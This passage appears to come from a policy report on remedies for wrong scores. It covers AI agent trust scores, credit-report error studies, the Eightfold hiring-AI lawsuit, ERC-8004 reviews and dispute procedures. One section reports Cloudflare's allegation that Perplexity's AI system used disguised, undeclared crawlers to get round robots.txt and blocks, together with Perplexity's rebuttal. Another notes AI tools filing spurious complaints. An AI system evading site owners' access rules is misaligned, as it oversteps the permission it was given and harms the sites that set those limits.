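A pending case may clarify when the maker of an AI-generated score counts as a consumer reporting agency. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in California. Their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), describes a system that scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success" and sends the scores to employers. They allege that Eightfold uses social media profiles, location data and internet activity as well as the application itself, and that employers often discard low-ranked candidates before anyone reads their applications. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the system allegedly labels people with terms like "team player" or "introvert".

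The applicants argue that Eightfold makes consumer reports without giving people the chance to see and dispute them. They don't claim that the scores discriminate, and they don't need to prove that their own scores were wrong. They cite 2024 guidance in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the view that a company could be "assembling" or "evaluating" consumer information if it collected such data to train a scoring algorithm for employers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. Epstein Becker Green points out that this didn't change the FCRA, so the court must interpret the law for itself. Also in May 2025, the bureau dropped a separate proposal that would have brought more data brokers under the FCRA.

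Eightfold denies the allegations. It argues that it sells software for employers' internal use and neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports. It calls the FCRA "a lasting solution — just to a different problem", according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The trial lawyer Jon Polenberg takes a similar position in TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He says the court should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system. If the employer did all this with a tool it had bought, he argues, the toolmaker is no more a reporting agency than a company that sells database software.

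Courts have declined to extend the Act to new online products before. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a Consumer Report* (2015) describes one such ruling, about a LinkedIn tool for finding a job candidate's references.

The case moved to federal court, where Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case in September.

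Polenberg's questions would divide agent scorers. A bot-detection program that a shop installs to analyse its own visitors resembles the tool he describes, but a registry like Experian's doesn't, because the scorer maintains the record, computes the number and sends it to shops that had no part in making it. If Eightfold won because it only supplies software, Experian would still need a different defence. A victory for the applicants wouldn't settle the headphones case either. Employment is one of the purposes named in the definition of a consumer report, so the court can rule for the applicants without deciding whether a shop that refuses an order has judged anyone's eligibility.

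### A sole trader

A carpenter who runs a purchasing agent in her own name is an individual, so being in business doesn't by itself remove her protection under the FCRA. *The Consumer Report*, a guide from Consumer Attorneys, a law firm that represents consumers, argues that a report on her may still qualify as a consumer report if she is personally liable for the credit or if the information can reasonably be linked to her. If a timber supplier consulted her agent's score before deciding whether to give her a month to pay, she could argue that the score is a consumer report because she would owe the debt personally. If the supplier refused, ECOA would entitle her to its reasons.

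If she offers to pay immediately, she loses both arguments, because ECOA no longer applies and the business need in EPIC's list of permitted purposes covers only transactions for personal, family or household use. She could therefore have an arguable FCRA claim if a faulty score stops her agent from buying a sofa for her home, but not if the same score stops it from buying timber for her workshop. If she turned the business into a company and the agent's record moved to the company's name, she would lose the claim over the trade credit too.

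### Individuals in the European Union

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person, including a sole trader, however the scorer intends to use it. A person can ask the scorer for a copy of their data and have inaccurate data corrected, and the scorer must normally answer within a month. The person doesn't need to show that anyone refused them credit or anything else.

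These rights still depend on a link between the agent's record and the person. A score for one customer's agent, tied to that customer's verified identity, would be personal data, but a single rating for an agent with millions of users generally would not. The carpenter could therefore have a false report removed from her own agent's record, while the traveller might have no claim over a shopping service's shared score.

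Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A business may make such decisions when it needs them for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must then let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Legislation can also authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

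For years, a scorer could argue that it had made no decision. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau, argued this after a bank refused someone a loan and the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it had only supplied information to the bank, which made the decision.

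The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. Computing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22, the court held, if the party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. In SCHUFA's case a low score led the bank to refuse in almost every instance. The court was concerned that the applicant would otherwise fall between two businesses: a bank that owed an explanation but didn't know how the score came about, and a bureau that knew but owed nothing. (A later judgment, C-203/22, deals with what the explanation must contain.)

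The headphones shop is in the same position as the bank. It knows only the number, and its software refuses every agent below 0.5, so it draws as strongly on the score as a business can. If the score belongs to an identifiable person, the doubt is whether the refusal affects them significantly enough. The GDPR's own examples are the refusal of an online credit application and automated recruitment, which matter far more than one pair of headphones. Someone whose agent is refused by most shops, or who can't book travel or buy medicine without it, would have a stronger case. But each shop sees only its own refusal, so the person would need evidence of the others.

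The Digital Omnibus proposals would make it harder for a person with a wrong score to use some of these protections. The Commission proposed to clarify that a business can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it instead. The right to contest the decision would remain. The Commission also proposed to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a business with no realistic means of identifying the person. A shop that receives an anonymous token and a score might then have no data protection duties to the traveller, though a scorer that knows the traveller's identity still would.

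The credit-scoring rules in the EU's AI Act would cover an agent score only if its purpose included judging whether a person is likely to repay. The Act classes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A person refused a loan because of such a system can ask the lender to explain the system's role. But the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from this category, and many agent scorers would describe their products that way.

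The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring, and when a lender must comply depends on that change. A postponement doesn't affect anyone's rights under the GDPR.

### The three parties compared

The table shows what each party could claim over a wrong agent score. "Nothing" marks a gap.

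| Law | Company operator | Sole trader | Consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA (US) | Nothing | Arguable for credit on which the trader is personally liable; nothing for ordinary business purchases | Access, dispute and notice if the score is a consumer report; doubtful for a fraud check at a shop |
| ECOA (US) | Reasons for a refusal of credit, sometimes only on request; no correction | Same as a company | Reasons for a refusal of credit; no correction |
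| FTC Act, Section 5 (US) | No claim of its own; the FTC may act | Same as a company | Same as a company |
| GDPR (EU) | Nothing | Access and correction if the data relates to the trader; human review of significant automated decisions | Same as a sole trader |
| Regulation 2019/1150 (EU; repeal proposed) | Reasons and a complaint procedure when a platform suspends it as a seller; nothing when its agent is a buyer | Same as a company | Nothing |
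| AI Act, credit-scoring rules (EU; delay proposed) | Nothing | Explanation of a lender's decision; nothing for fraud detection | Same as a sole trader |

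## How often is the record behind a score wrong?

A right to correct a record matters more if such records are often wrong. Outsiders can't inspect the files behind commercial agent scores such as Experian's, so the evidence has to come from records researchers can check. These include credit reports, because people know roughly what they owe and to whom, and ERC-8004's reviews, because anyone can read them.

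### The FTC's study of credit reports

In 2003 Congress told the FTC to find out how accurate credit reports were. After two pilot studies, the FTC reported its main results in December 2012. It had recruited 1,001 people who resembled the general public in their demographics and credit scores. A study associate helped each person check their reports from the three national bureaus, 2,968 reports in all, for possible errors. The participants then used the ordinary FCRA process to dispute any that could affect their credit standing. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, rescored the reports so that the FTC could compare each person's scores before and after the disputes.

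| Result | Share of participants | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Found a potentially material error | 26% | The participant believed that an entry which could affect a score was wrong |
| Had a report changed | 21% | A bureau altered at least one report after a dispute |
| Had a score change | 13% | The alteration moved at least one score |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 5% | The new score put the person in a category to which lenders offer better terms |

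About four in five of the people who filed a dispute had their record changed, which accounts for the drop from 26% to 21%. Many of these changes didn't affect a score, because scoring models give some entries little or no weight. Many of the score changes made no difference to a lender. Someone who goes from 790 to 800 already qualified for the best rates, while someone who goes from 615 to 625 may get past a lender's minimum of 620. Only about one participant in 20 had a score change of more than 25 points, and one in 250 had one of more than 100.

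The 21% is the better guide to the quality of the bureaus' records, while the 5% is the better guide to how many people the mistakes were probably harming. Both figures are inexact because a bureau must delete any entry that the furnisher fails to verify, so some deleted entries may have been true, and some rejected disputes may have been valid. Participants also had little reason to dispute mistakes in their own favour, so the study is much more informative about false negatives, such as a reliable borrower with a bad score, than about false positives.

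If a trust score has a cut-off, errors would similarly be more common than harmful errors. At the headphones shop, an error that lowers an agent's score from 0.9 to 0.8 changes nothing, while one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 blocks every order. Most people apply for credit only occasionally, but a popular agent may meet such a cut-off thousands of times a day. Even if only 5% of agents had an error that mattered, shops could refuse a very large number of orders.

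### Counting people or counting reports

A year before the FTC finished its study, the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a research group, published a similar one funded by the credit bureaus' trade association. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) reports that PERC's participants found possible errors in 19.1% of credit reports, against 23.9% in the FTC's study. Corrections raised a score by 25 points or more in about 1% of PERC's reports and 2% of the FTC's. The industry interprets these results to mean that credit reports contain a fair number of mistakes, but few damaging ones.

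Consumer groups prefer to report the number of people affected. The press converted the FTC's results into 42 million people with errors in their credit files, which implies that about 200 million people have files. On that base, the 5% whose errors could affect the terms of a loan come to 10 million people.

Error rates differ greatly depending on whether they count people or reports. Turner and colleagues give the example of ten people with three reports each, two of whom find an error in one report. The error rate is 20% of people but only 6.67% of reports. They fairly criticize journalists and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, for comparing one kind of rate with the other. But they seem to make the same mistake when they write that 2.2% of the FTC's participants had errors that put them in a worse risk tier. The FTC's figure is 5%. The 2.2% would make sense as a share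 of reports, since it is about 65 reports, or slightly more than one for each of the roughly 50 people affected.

A shop that consults one scorer needs the error rate per report. An operator whose agent has a file with every scorer should care more about the error rate per agent, because an error in any file can lose it customers.

### Why other surveys give such different answers

Surveys of volunteers find many more errors. In 2004 the US Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, reported mistakes in 79% of the credit reports it surveyed. When Consumer Reports, another consumer organisation, asked volunteers to check their credit reports in 2021, 34% found at least one error. In its 2024 survey, 44% did, and 27% found errors that Consumer Reports classed as serious.

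People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and those who find one are more likely to send in the form. Volunteer surveys may also count a misspelled name or an old address, which the FTC would not have treated as material, and they usually take the volunteer's word that an entry is wrong. The rise from 34% to 44% is weak evidence that reports got worse, because the two surveys had different volunteers. The FTC's study had a milder selection bias. Only 3.9% of the people it approached took part, and it could match them to the public by credit score but not by how worried they were about their reports.

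Counting complaints produces a lower estimate. In 1992 the consultants Arthur Andersen studied people who had been refused credit, on behalf of the credit bureaus' trade association. Only 8% of them asked for their report. Based on the few who then got the decision reversed, the study implied that errors had caused the refusal for 0.24% of applicants. This method counts everyone who never asked for their report as having an accurate one. A company that scores agents could report an even lower error rate today, because most operators don't know they have a score to complain about.

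Disagreement between scorers is easier to measure than error because no one has to establish the truth. In 2002 the Consumer Federation of America and a trade group compared the scores that different bureaus gave the same people. The gap was at least 50 points for 29% of files and at least 100 points for 4%. A gap doesn't show which bureau is wrong, or whether either is. But an operator could run the same comparison without access to any scorer's files.

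### How a wrong entry gets into a file

A mixed file is one in which a credit bureau has combined the records of two people, often relatives or strangers with similar names, so that one person's debts appear under the other's name. A scorer that identifies agents by network address could similarly combine the records of agents that run on the same cloud service.

Stricter matching can't catch an entry created by identity theft, because the thief opened the account with the victim's correct name, birth date and Social Security number. It wouldn't catch an impostor who had stolen an agent's signing key either.

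Stale entries were once accurate but are now out of date. A lender may fail to report that a customer has paid off a debt, or a bureau may keep a late payment on file beyond the seven years that the FCRA generally allows. An agent's record can go stale overnight, for example when the operator fixes a fault that made the agent flood websites with requests.

Loose matching is a common cause of mixed files, and bureaus largely choose how loosely to match. A bureau that accepts partial matches will include more false entries, but it will also keep some true ones that an exact match would leave out because a furnisher made a typing error or the person moved house. Lenders, who pay for the reports, generally fear a missing debt more than a false one, so bureaus have a commercial reason to match loosely.

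### *TransUnion v. Ramirez* and "maximum possible accuracy"

The FCRA requires a bureau to follow reasonable procedures aimed at "maximum possible accuracy", but it does not guarantee error-free reports. Someone who sues must normally show that the report was inaccurate and that a reasonable bureau would have taken more care. Many courts also treat a literally true entry as inaccurate if it is seriously misleading. If the bureau was careless, the person can recover only for actual harm. If it broke the law knowingly or recklessly, a court can award $100 to $1,000 without proof of the amount of harm, and can add punitive damages.

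TransUnion, one of the three national bureaus, failed this standard with a product that warned businesses about terrorists and drug traffickers. The US Treasury keeps a list of people with whom it is generally illegal to do business. TransUnion's software compared the first and last name on a credit report with the names on the list, and added an alert if it found the same or a similar name. It didn't compare birth dates, although TransUnion had them. A federal appeals court had already ruled against the company in 2010 over an alert on a woman whose birth date was decades from the listed person's.

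In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealer in California with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, saw the alert and told Ramirez that it wouldn't sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy without the alert. It told him in a separate letter that his name was a potential match, but didn't explain how to dispute it. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a family trip to Mexico.

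He sued on behalf of 8,185 people who TransUnion had sent similar letters to over seven months. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300 in statutory and punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of these people could not recover damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors during the seven months, and the Court held that they had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation, and could sue over the company's matching procedures. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but there was no evidence that TransUnion had sent it to anyone in that period. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer. Only Ramirez could recover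 on the separate claims about TransUnion's badly designed letters. Justice Thomas argued in dissent that Congress had given each person a right to accurate handling of their own file, and that violating that right should be enough to sue.

Name-only matching would be even less reliable for agents than for people. A person can't easily use someone else's name at a car dealer, but any program can identify itself to a website as a well-known agent with one line of code. A scorer that records conduct under the name a program gives, without checking a signature or network address, repeats TransUnion's mistake.

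The ruling would also limit the claims of a consumer who could bring an agent's score under the FCRA. The consumer could probably seek damages for a false entry that had led to a refusal, but probably not for one that no shop had requested. But the consumer would need to know which shops had received the score. In *Ramirez*, the two sides agreed on the figure of 1,853 because TransUnion had records of where its reports went.

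### Reviews without evidence on ERC-8004

The largest public record of agents' conduct is less reliable than credit reports. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined every review posted up to May 13, 2026 on three of the blockchains that host ERC-8004 (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base), about 155,000 reviews from fewer than 3,800 reviewers. On Ethereum, 98.7% of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The figure was 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain.

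A review without a receipt may still be true, because ERC-8004 makes evidence optional and a satisfied customer has little reason to attach any. The researchers therefore also looked for payments. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers, who wrote 5.1% of the reviews, had ever sent the type of transfer used by x402, a common payment system for agents. The other reviews aren't necessarily invented, since their writers may have tried a free service or paid in another way. Still, a credit bureau with similar records would be accepting reports of late payment from companies that mostly couldn't show they had ever lent anyone money.

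Even honest reviews can produce a wrong score, because ERC-8004 lets reviewers use any scale. Reviews tagged "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some people were rating out of 5 and others out of 100. If one customer gives an agent 4 out of 5 and another gives it 86 out of 100, the plain average is 45, which looks poor even though both customers liked the agent. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 recorded an agent's revenue rather than a rating.

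Scores for the same agent also disagree across blockchains. The researchers found 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores were not significantly correlated. A person's scores from different credit bureaus can differ by 50 points, but they tend to rise and fall together.

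The researchers flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably coordinated. A new blockchain account needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so they traced where each reviewer's first funds came from. They treated accounts whose funds led back to the same source as a group that one party might control.

The flag proves that the accounts had a common source of money, but not that they had a common owner or that their reviews were false. A company might fund accounts for its staff or customers, and a currency exchange can be the first funder of thousands of unrelated users. The study removes some innocent cases by excluding funders that are automated contracts, and it describes the groups as "candidate" campaigns. Members of the largest groups gave many agents the same scores with the same tags, which makes coordination more likely. But measuring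 how often the flag is wrong would require a set of accounts whose real owners are known. The flag can also miss coordinated reviewers who funded their accounts separately.

A scorer that filtered out the flagged accounts would lose 92.6% of the scored reviews on Base, 96.3% on BNB Smart Chain and 41.4% on Ethereum. On Base, 86.8% of the rated agents would have no reviews left. An honest operator with a good record would be left with few reviews if its real customers happened to share a funder.

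Suspicious reviews sometimes lower an agent's score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Even an operator that has never bought a review therefore has reason to want better evidence, because false reviews may be keeping its score down.

These measurements cover the registry's first months. The registry had about 173,000 agents on the three blockchains in May, and *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October. The record may have improved since, but reviewers still don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent.

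### Whose traffic was it? Cloudflare and Perplexity

A person can usually say whether a debt on their credit report is theirs, but in August 2025 Cloudflare and Perplexity disagreed about who had sent several million requests a day. Cloudflare removed Perplexity's bot from its Verified list, saying that Perplexity was crawling websites in disguise. Corral, Singhal and colleagues set out Cloudflare's evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

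The investigation began after customers who had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots found that Perplexity could still access their pages. Cloudflare then registered several new domains that no search engine had indexed. Each had a robots.txt file (which lists what bots may fetch) that forbade all automated access, and Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's known bots. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about these sites, it gave details of their content.

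Cloudflare says that after a block, requests arrived from software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses changed as Cloudflare blocked them. Using machine learning and network signals, Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million such requests a day to Perplexity, on top of 20 to 25 million from its declared bot. Cloudflare also ran the same test on ChatGPT, which stopped when the site told it to.

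Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* that Cloudflare had blamed the wrong company. Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers in the cloud for many customers. It said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. If that is right, at least 98% of the disguised traffic that Cloudflare attributed to Perplexity came from somebody else. Perplexity also complained that Cloudflare had obscured its methods and declined to answer questions about them.

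Perplexity's second argument doesn't depend on who sent the traffic. The company said its assistant fetches a page only when it needs the page to answer a person's question, and doesn't store the page or train on it. In its view, this makes the assistant more like a browser than a crawler, so the rules for crawlers shouldn't apply. Better records wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what counts as misconduct.

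Cloudflare's evidence is stronger for the test sites than for the millions of requests. Perplexity's written reply doesn't mention the test sites, and the BrowserBase explanation doesn't account for how Perplexity's product could describe pages that were closed to it. Perplexity may even have fetched those pages through BrowserBase, within the 45,000 daily requests it admits to. Cloudflare bases the larger figure on a fingerprint it hasn't let outsiders check, and Perplexity hasn't published logs to support its own number. Comparing BrowserBase's customer records with Cloudflare's logs could probably settle the question. Cloudflare may well have been right to delist Perplexity even though it was wrong about most of the traffic.

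Cloudflare has since given BrowserBase a recognised identity of its own. BrowserBase's chief executive endorsed Cloudflare's system of signed requests in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase Verified* lists the service as an "intermediary", meaning its customers can control what it does. Cloudflare is also experimenting with a way to pass on information about the end user, which would help to attribute this kind of traffic correctly.

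On October 16, 2026, Cloudflare announced in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that it is monitoring whether bots on its list keep to the rules after approval. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that each bot will get a "trust band" based on whether it obeys robots.txt and slows down when a site tells it to. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and the behaviour behind them. It also plans to let customers set a minimum band later, but has given no date. In the announcement, Cloudflare cites the removal of Perplexity as a precedent.

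The bands' error rate will depend partly on which requests Cloudflare counts. If it counts only requests that carry the bot's own signature, it will rarely blame one operator for another's traffic, but it will miss an operator that misbehaves under a false name. If it also counts traffic it attributes by fingerprint, it can catch that operator, but it risks repeating the error Perplexity alleges.

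## Do dispute and correction rights fix the errors?

Dispute and correction rights fix many errors. In the FTC's 2012 study, about four in five of the people who disputed an entry had their record changed. But a bureau can change a record without finding out whether it was wrong, or confirm it without looking at the evidence against it. The right to dispute helps most when the company that supplied the entry notices its own mistake.

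### From complaint to correction

Suppose a credit report shows an unpaid card debt that the borrower paid months ago. Section 611 of the FCRA, the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, lets her dispute the entry free of charge and attach evidence such as a bank statement. Within five business days, the bureau must notify the furnisher, here the card issuer, and pass on all the relevant information she supplied. The bureau has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more relevant information during that time. It can stop early if it reasonably judges the dispute frivolous, but it must tell her why and what information is missing.

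The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) described the next step in its *Consent Order* (2025) settling a case against Equifax, one of the three national bureaus. Equifax usually contacts the furnisher through e-OSCAR, a messaging system it owns jointly with three other credit reporting agencies. It sends a form with one or two numeric codes for the type of dispute, sometimes a short text, and any documents from the borrower. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code for keeping, changing or deleting the entry. It can supply corrected account details, but has no way to explain what it checked.

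The bureau must correct or delete an entry that is wrong, incomplete or unverifiable, so on paper the borrower wins whenever the furnisher can't back up its report. The bureau must send her the result and a revised report within five business days of finishing its investigation. If she loses, she can add a statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it, and any later report that contains the entry must include the statement or a summary.

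A deleted entry may return only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the borrower within five business days of restoring it. The bureau has to notify recipients of the old report about a deletion only if the borrower asks and names them, and only if they received the report in the past six months, or two years if it was for employment.

### When the furnisher's word decides the case

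The FCRA requires a bureau to consider the borrower's evidence. The CFPB found that in the vast majority of disputes Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without any review, even when the borrower's documents contradicted it. Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Equifax's online dispute form offered fewer than a quarter of the dispute codes that the company used internally, so people often couldn't describe their problem accurately. Equifax generally required a document to show the full account number, although many genuine letters from lenders show only part of it. It didn't publish these criteria or tell people why it had rejected their documents. Its staff never looked at most of the documents that arrived online, which broke Equifax's own rules.

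Disputing an entry repeatedly didn't necessarily help. After two disputes about the same entry within 90 days, Equifax presumed that further disputes were frivolous unless they contained new information. It had no adequate way to check whether the person was disputing it again because its first investigation had failed.

ProPublica (2026) reports that the credit score of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed the loan twice with all three bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. Each bureau replied that it had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible for the loan. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it didn't believe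 the request came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

Bureaus have understandable reasons to defer to furnishers. A lender knows more about its own accounts than a bureau does, and its answer will often be right. Checking independently is also expensive. According to ProPublica, TransUnion had 171 workers for disputes covering 38 million entries in 2021. That is about 222,000 entries per worker, which would leave roughly half a minute to examine each one. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff, but hasn't said how many.

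A furnisher often checks a disputed report against the same records that produced it. If a card issuer credited a borrower's payment to someone else's account, it will look at her account, find no payment and confirm the debt. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) compares the bureaus to "a judge who always rules for the defendant". The comparison is fair when the furnisher stands by its mistake, but borrowers do win some disputes, because furnishers sometimes correct themselves or fail to answer.

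Under the CFPB's order, Equifax may no longer adopt a furnisher's answer without evaluating it, and must look into answers that make no sense or conflict with its other data. It must also track how often each furnisher gives illogical answers, how often people dispute the same entry again, and how often the furnisher insists that its report was right. These figures should help Equifax decide whether to remove all of a furnisher's data if its investigations are persistently poor.

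### Errors that return, and errors outside the file

An error that is deleted after a dispute can come back. Equifax normally hid a deleted entry but kept a trace of it, so that its software could recognise the entry if it reappeared. Because the software looked for an almost exact match, if a lender sold the debt to a collector, the same false debt could return under the collector's name, and Equifax would treat it as new. When people complained that an entry had reappeared, Equifax typically didn't check whether it had deleted the entry before.

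Information removed from a credit report after a dispute may rarely reappear. When the FTC followed up its study of credit reports, it found that removed information had reappeared for only two people, about 1% of those whose reports the bureaus had changed. But the sample was small, and the follow-up could have missed later reappearances because debts can change hands years after a dispute.

Borrowers can also misunderstand the result of a dispute. Some of Equifax's letters said that it had both verified and deleted the same entry. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people that their investigations were still in progress after they had ended.

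The dispute procedure can't fix a mistake in the scoring software, because the entries in a borrower's file may all be correct. On March 17, 2022, Equifax put test code into a live scoring system. The system then used a fixed date instead of the current one to calculate things like whether someone had recently paid late. By the time Equifax fixed the mistake on April 8, it had given more than 600,000 people scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. CFPB investigators concluded that thousands may have received worse offers of credit.

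### What happens to people who lose

In 2015 the FTC published a survey of 121 participants from its earlier study who still had an unresolved dispute. Of these, 37 (31%) now accepted that the disputed information was correct. The other 84 (69%) still believed that at least one item was wrong, but half of them planned to give up the dispute.

A person can be sincerely mistaken about a debt, so the bureaus may have been right to reject some of the 84 people's disputes, as the 37 eventually conceded about theirs. Still, the 84 are about 8% of the 1,001 people in the original study. Even if only half of them were right, 42 people still had errors in their reports after disputing them.

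People who can't resolve a problem with a bureau can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint and publishes what the company says it did. A response of "relief" usually means that the bureau changed the person's report. A bureau may also close a complaint with an explanation, or give an "administrative response", for example if it suspects someone filed the complaint without the consumer's permission.

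The share of complaints that ended in relief has swung wildly:

| Period | Share with relief | Complaints counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Nearly 25% | Covered complaints about all three bureaus |
| 2021 | Under 2% | Covered complaints about all three bureaus |
| 2022, while the bureaus screened heavily for third parties | 14% | Complaints about all three bureaus |
| 2022, after they screened less | Over 56% | Complaints about all three bureaus |
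| 2024 | Nearly 20% | Complaints about Experian |
| 2025 | Under 1% | Complaints about Experian |

The 2019 and 2021 figures come from a CFPB report of January 2022. A "covered" complaint is about an error, or the investigation of one, and comes from someone who says they have already disputed the error with the credit bureau. The 2022 figures come from a law firm's summary, Foley & Lardner's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Issues 2022 Annual Report*. The Experian figures come from ProPublica. The rows don't cover identical groups, so small differences between them mean little.

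These swings are too large and quick to reflect changes in the accuracy of people's files. The bureaus' policies explain much of them. In 2021 all three began answering most complaints administratively. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Report Highlights Consumer Issues with Leading Credit Reporting Agencies* (2022), the regulator faulted them for not taking available steps to separate authorised third parties from unauthorised ones. After that criticism they changed their approach, and relief rose.

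### A rising count and falling rates

ProPublica found that TransUnion's relief rate also began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025, and by October the company was giving relief about half as often as before. Equifax had no similar decline. Yet the CFPB reports that the three bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024.

The total number of complaints that end in relief can rise while the rate of relief falls at some bureaus, because the number of complaints roughly doubled. Suppose three bureaus receive 100 complaints each in one year and 200 each in the next. In the first year, one bureau gives relief in 20 cases and the other two in 60 each. In the second year, the first bureau's rate falls to 1% (2 cases) and the second's to 30% (60 cases), while the third's stays at 60% (120 cases). Total relief rises from 140 cases to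 182, even though a person who complains to either of the first two bureaus is much less likely to get it.

The real figures follow the same pattern. Complaints about the three bureaus rose from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 5.1 million in 2025. The number that ended in relief rose by more than half, but because total complaints grew faster, the combined relief rate fell from roughly 52% to 41%.

ProPublica links the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, which began in February 2025. The agency froze investigations and dropped enforcement actions, including a lawsuit against TransUnion. Equifax, by contrast, had signed its consent order in January, agreeing to pay $15 million and to accept years of oversight. The timing fits the idea that bureaus correct more when a regulator is watching. But the comparison covers only three companies, and the order doesn't specifically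 mention how Equifax should handle CFPB complaints.

TransUnion explains the drop by saying that it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel. Some of those people may have had their reports corrected there, but nobody outside TransUnion can check. Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints, but it didn't answer ProPublica's questions about the drop. The CFPB adds that companies had used different definitions of relief, which may account for part of the difference between bureaus. Those differing definitions may also affect the CFPB's own count of 2.1 million.

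### Five million complaints

The CFPB received more than 150,000 credit-reporting complaints in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. It blames the increase on credit-repair firms that use its system as a business tool, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and companies that try to raise people's scores by disputing accurate entries. It also mentions AI tools that file on someone's behalf. Its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) describes AI agents as a way for "bad actors" to flood the system with duplicates and spurious claims. Experian has argued that the vast majority of recent complaints are illegitimate.

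Credit-repair firms create a real problem for the bureaus because they can dispute every negative entry in a client's file, true or false, and hope that some furnishers won't reply in time. Each true entry deleted this way makes the file less accurate, and the extra work delays corrections for people with real errors.

But nobody has shown that most of the complaints are bogus. The National Consumer Law Center points out that the CFPB's report for 2024 flagged only about 3% as possibly coming from unauthorised third parties. That figure probably misses some firms that hide their involvement. The center also argues that, because errors affect tens of millions of people, a small increase in the share who complain would produce an enormous increase in complaints. That is plausible, especially since one person can complain about up to four companies in a single session, but it doesn't explain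 why so many more people started complaining. Easier filing is a good candidate, and AI tools make both true and false complaints easier to send.

Companies' suspicions aren't a reliable measure either. They returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one national bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, returned more than 90% of these. The joint form makes it likely that the three bureaus receive similar complaints. If they do, that bureau's high share reflects its policy more than the people who complained to it.

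The CFPB has been tightening its complaint system. In February 2026 it added three warning pages that tell people to dispute with the credit bureau first and wait 45 days before they complain. The credit bureaus' trade association had asked for such a notice about a week earlier. The agency announced further changes on June 24, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026). Users who create accounts must now verify an email address and a mobile number, and companies have a new manual on how to classify their responses. The CFPB is also considering letting credit bureaus send back complaints from people who haven't disputed first.

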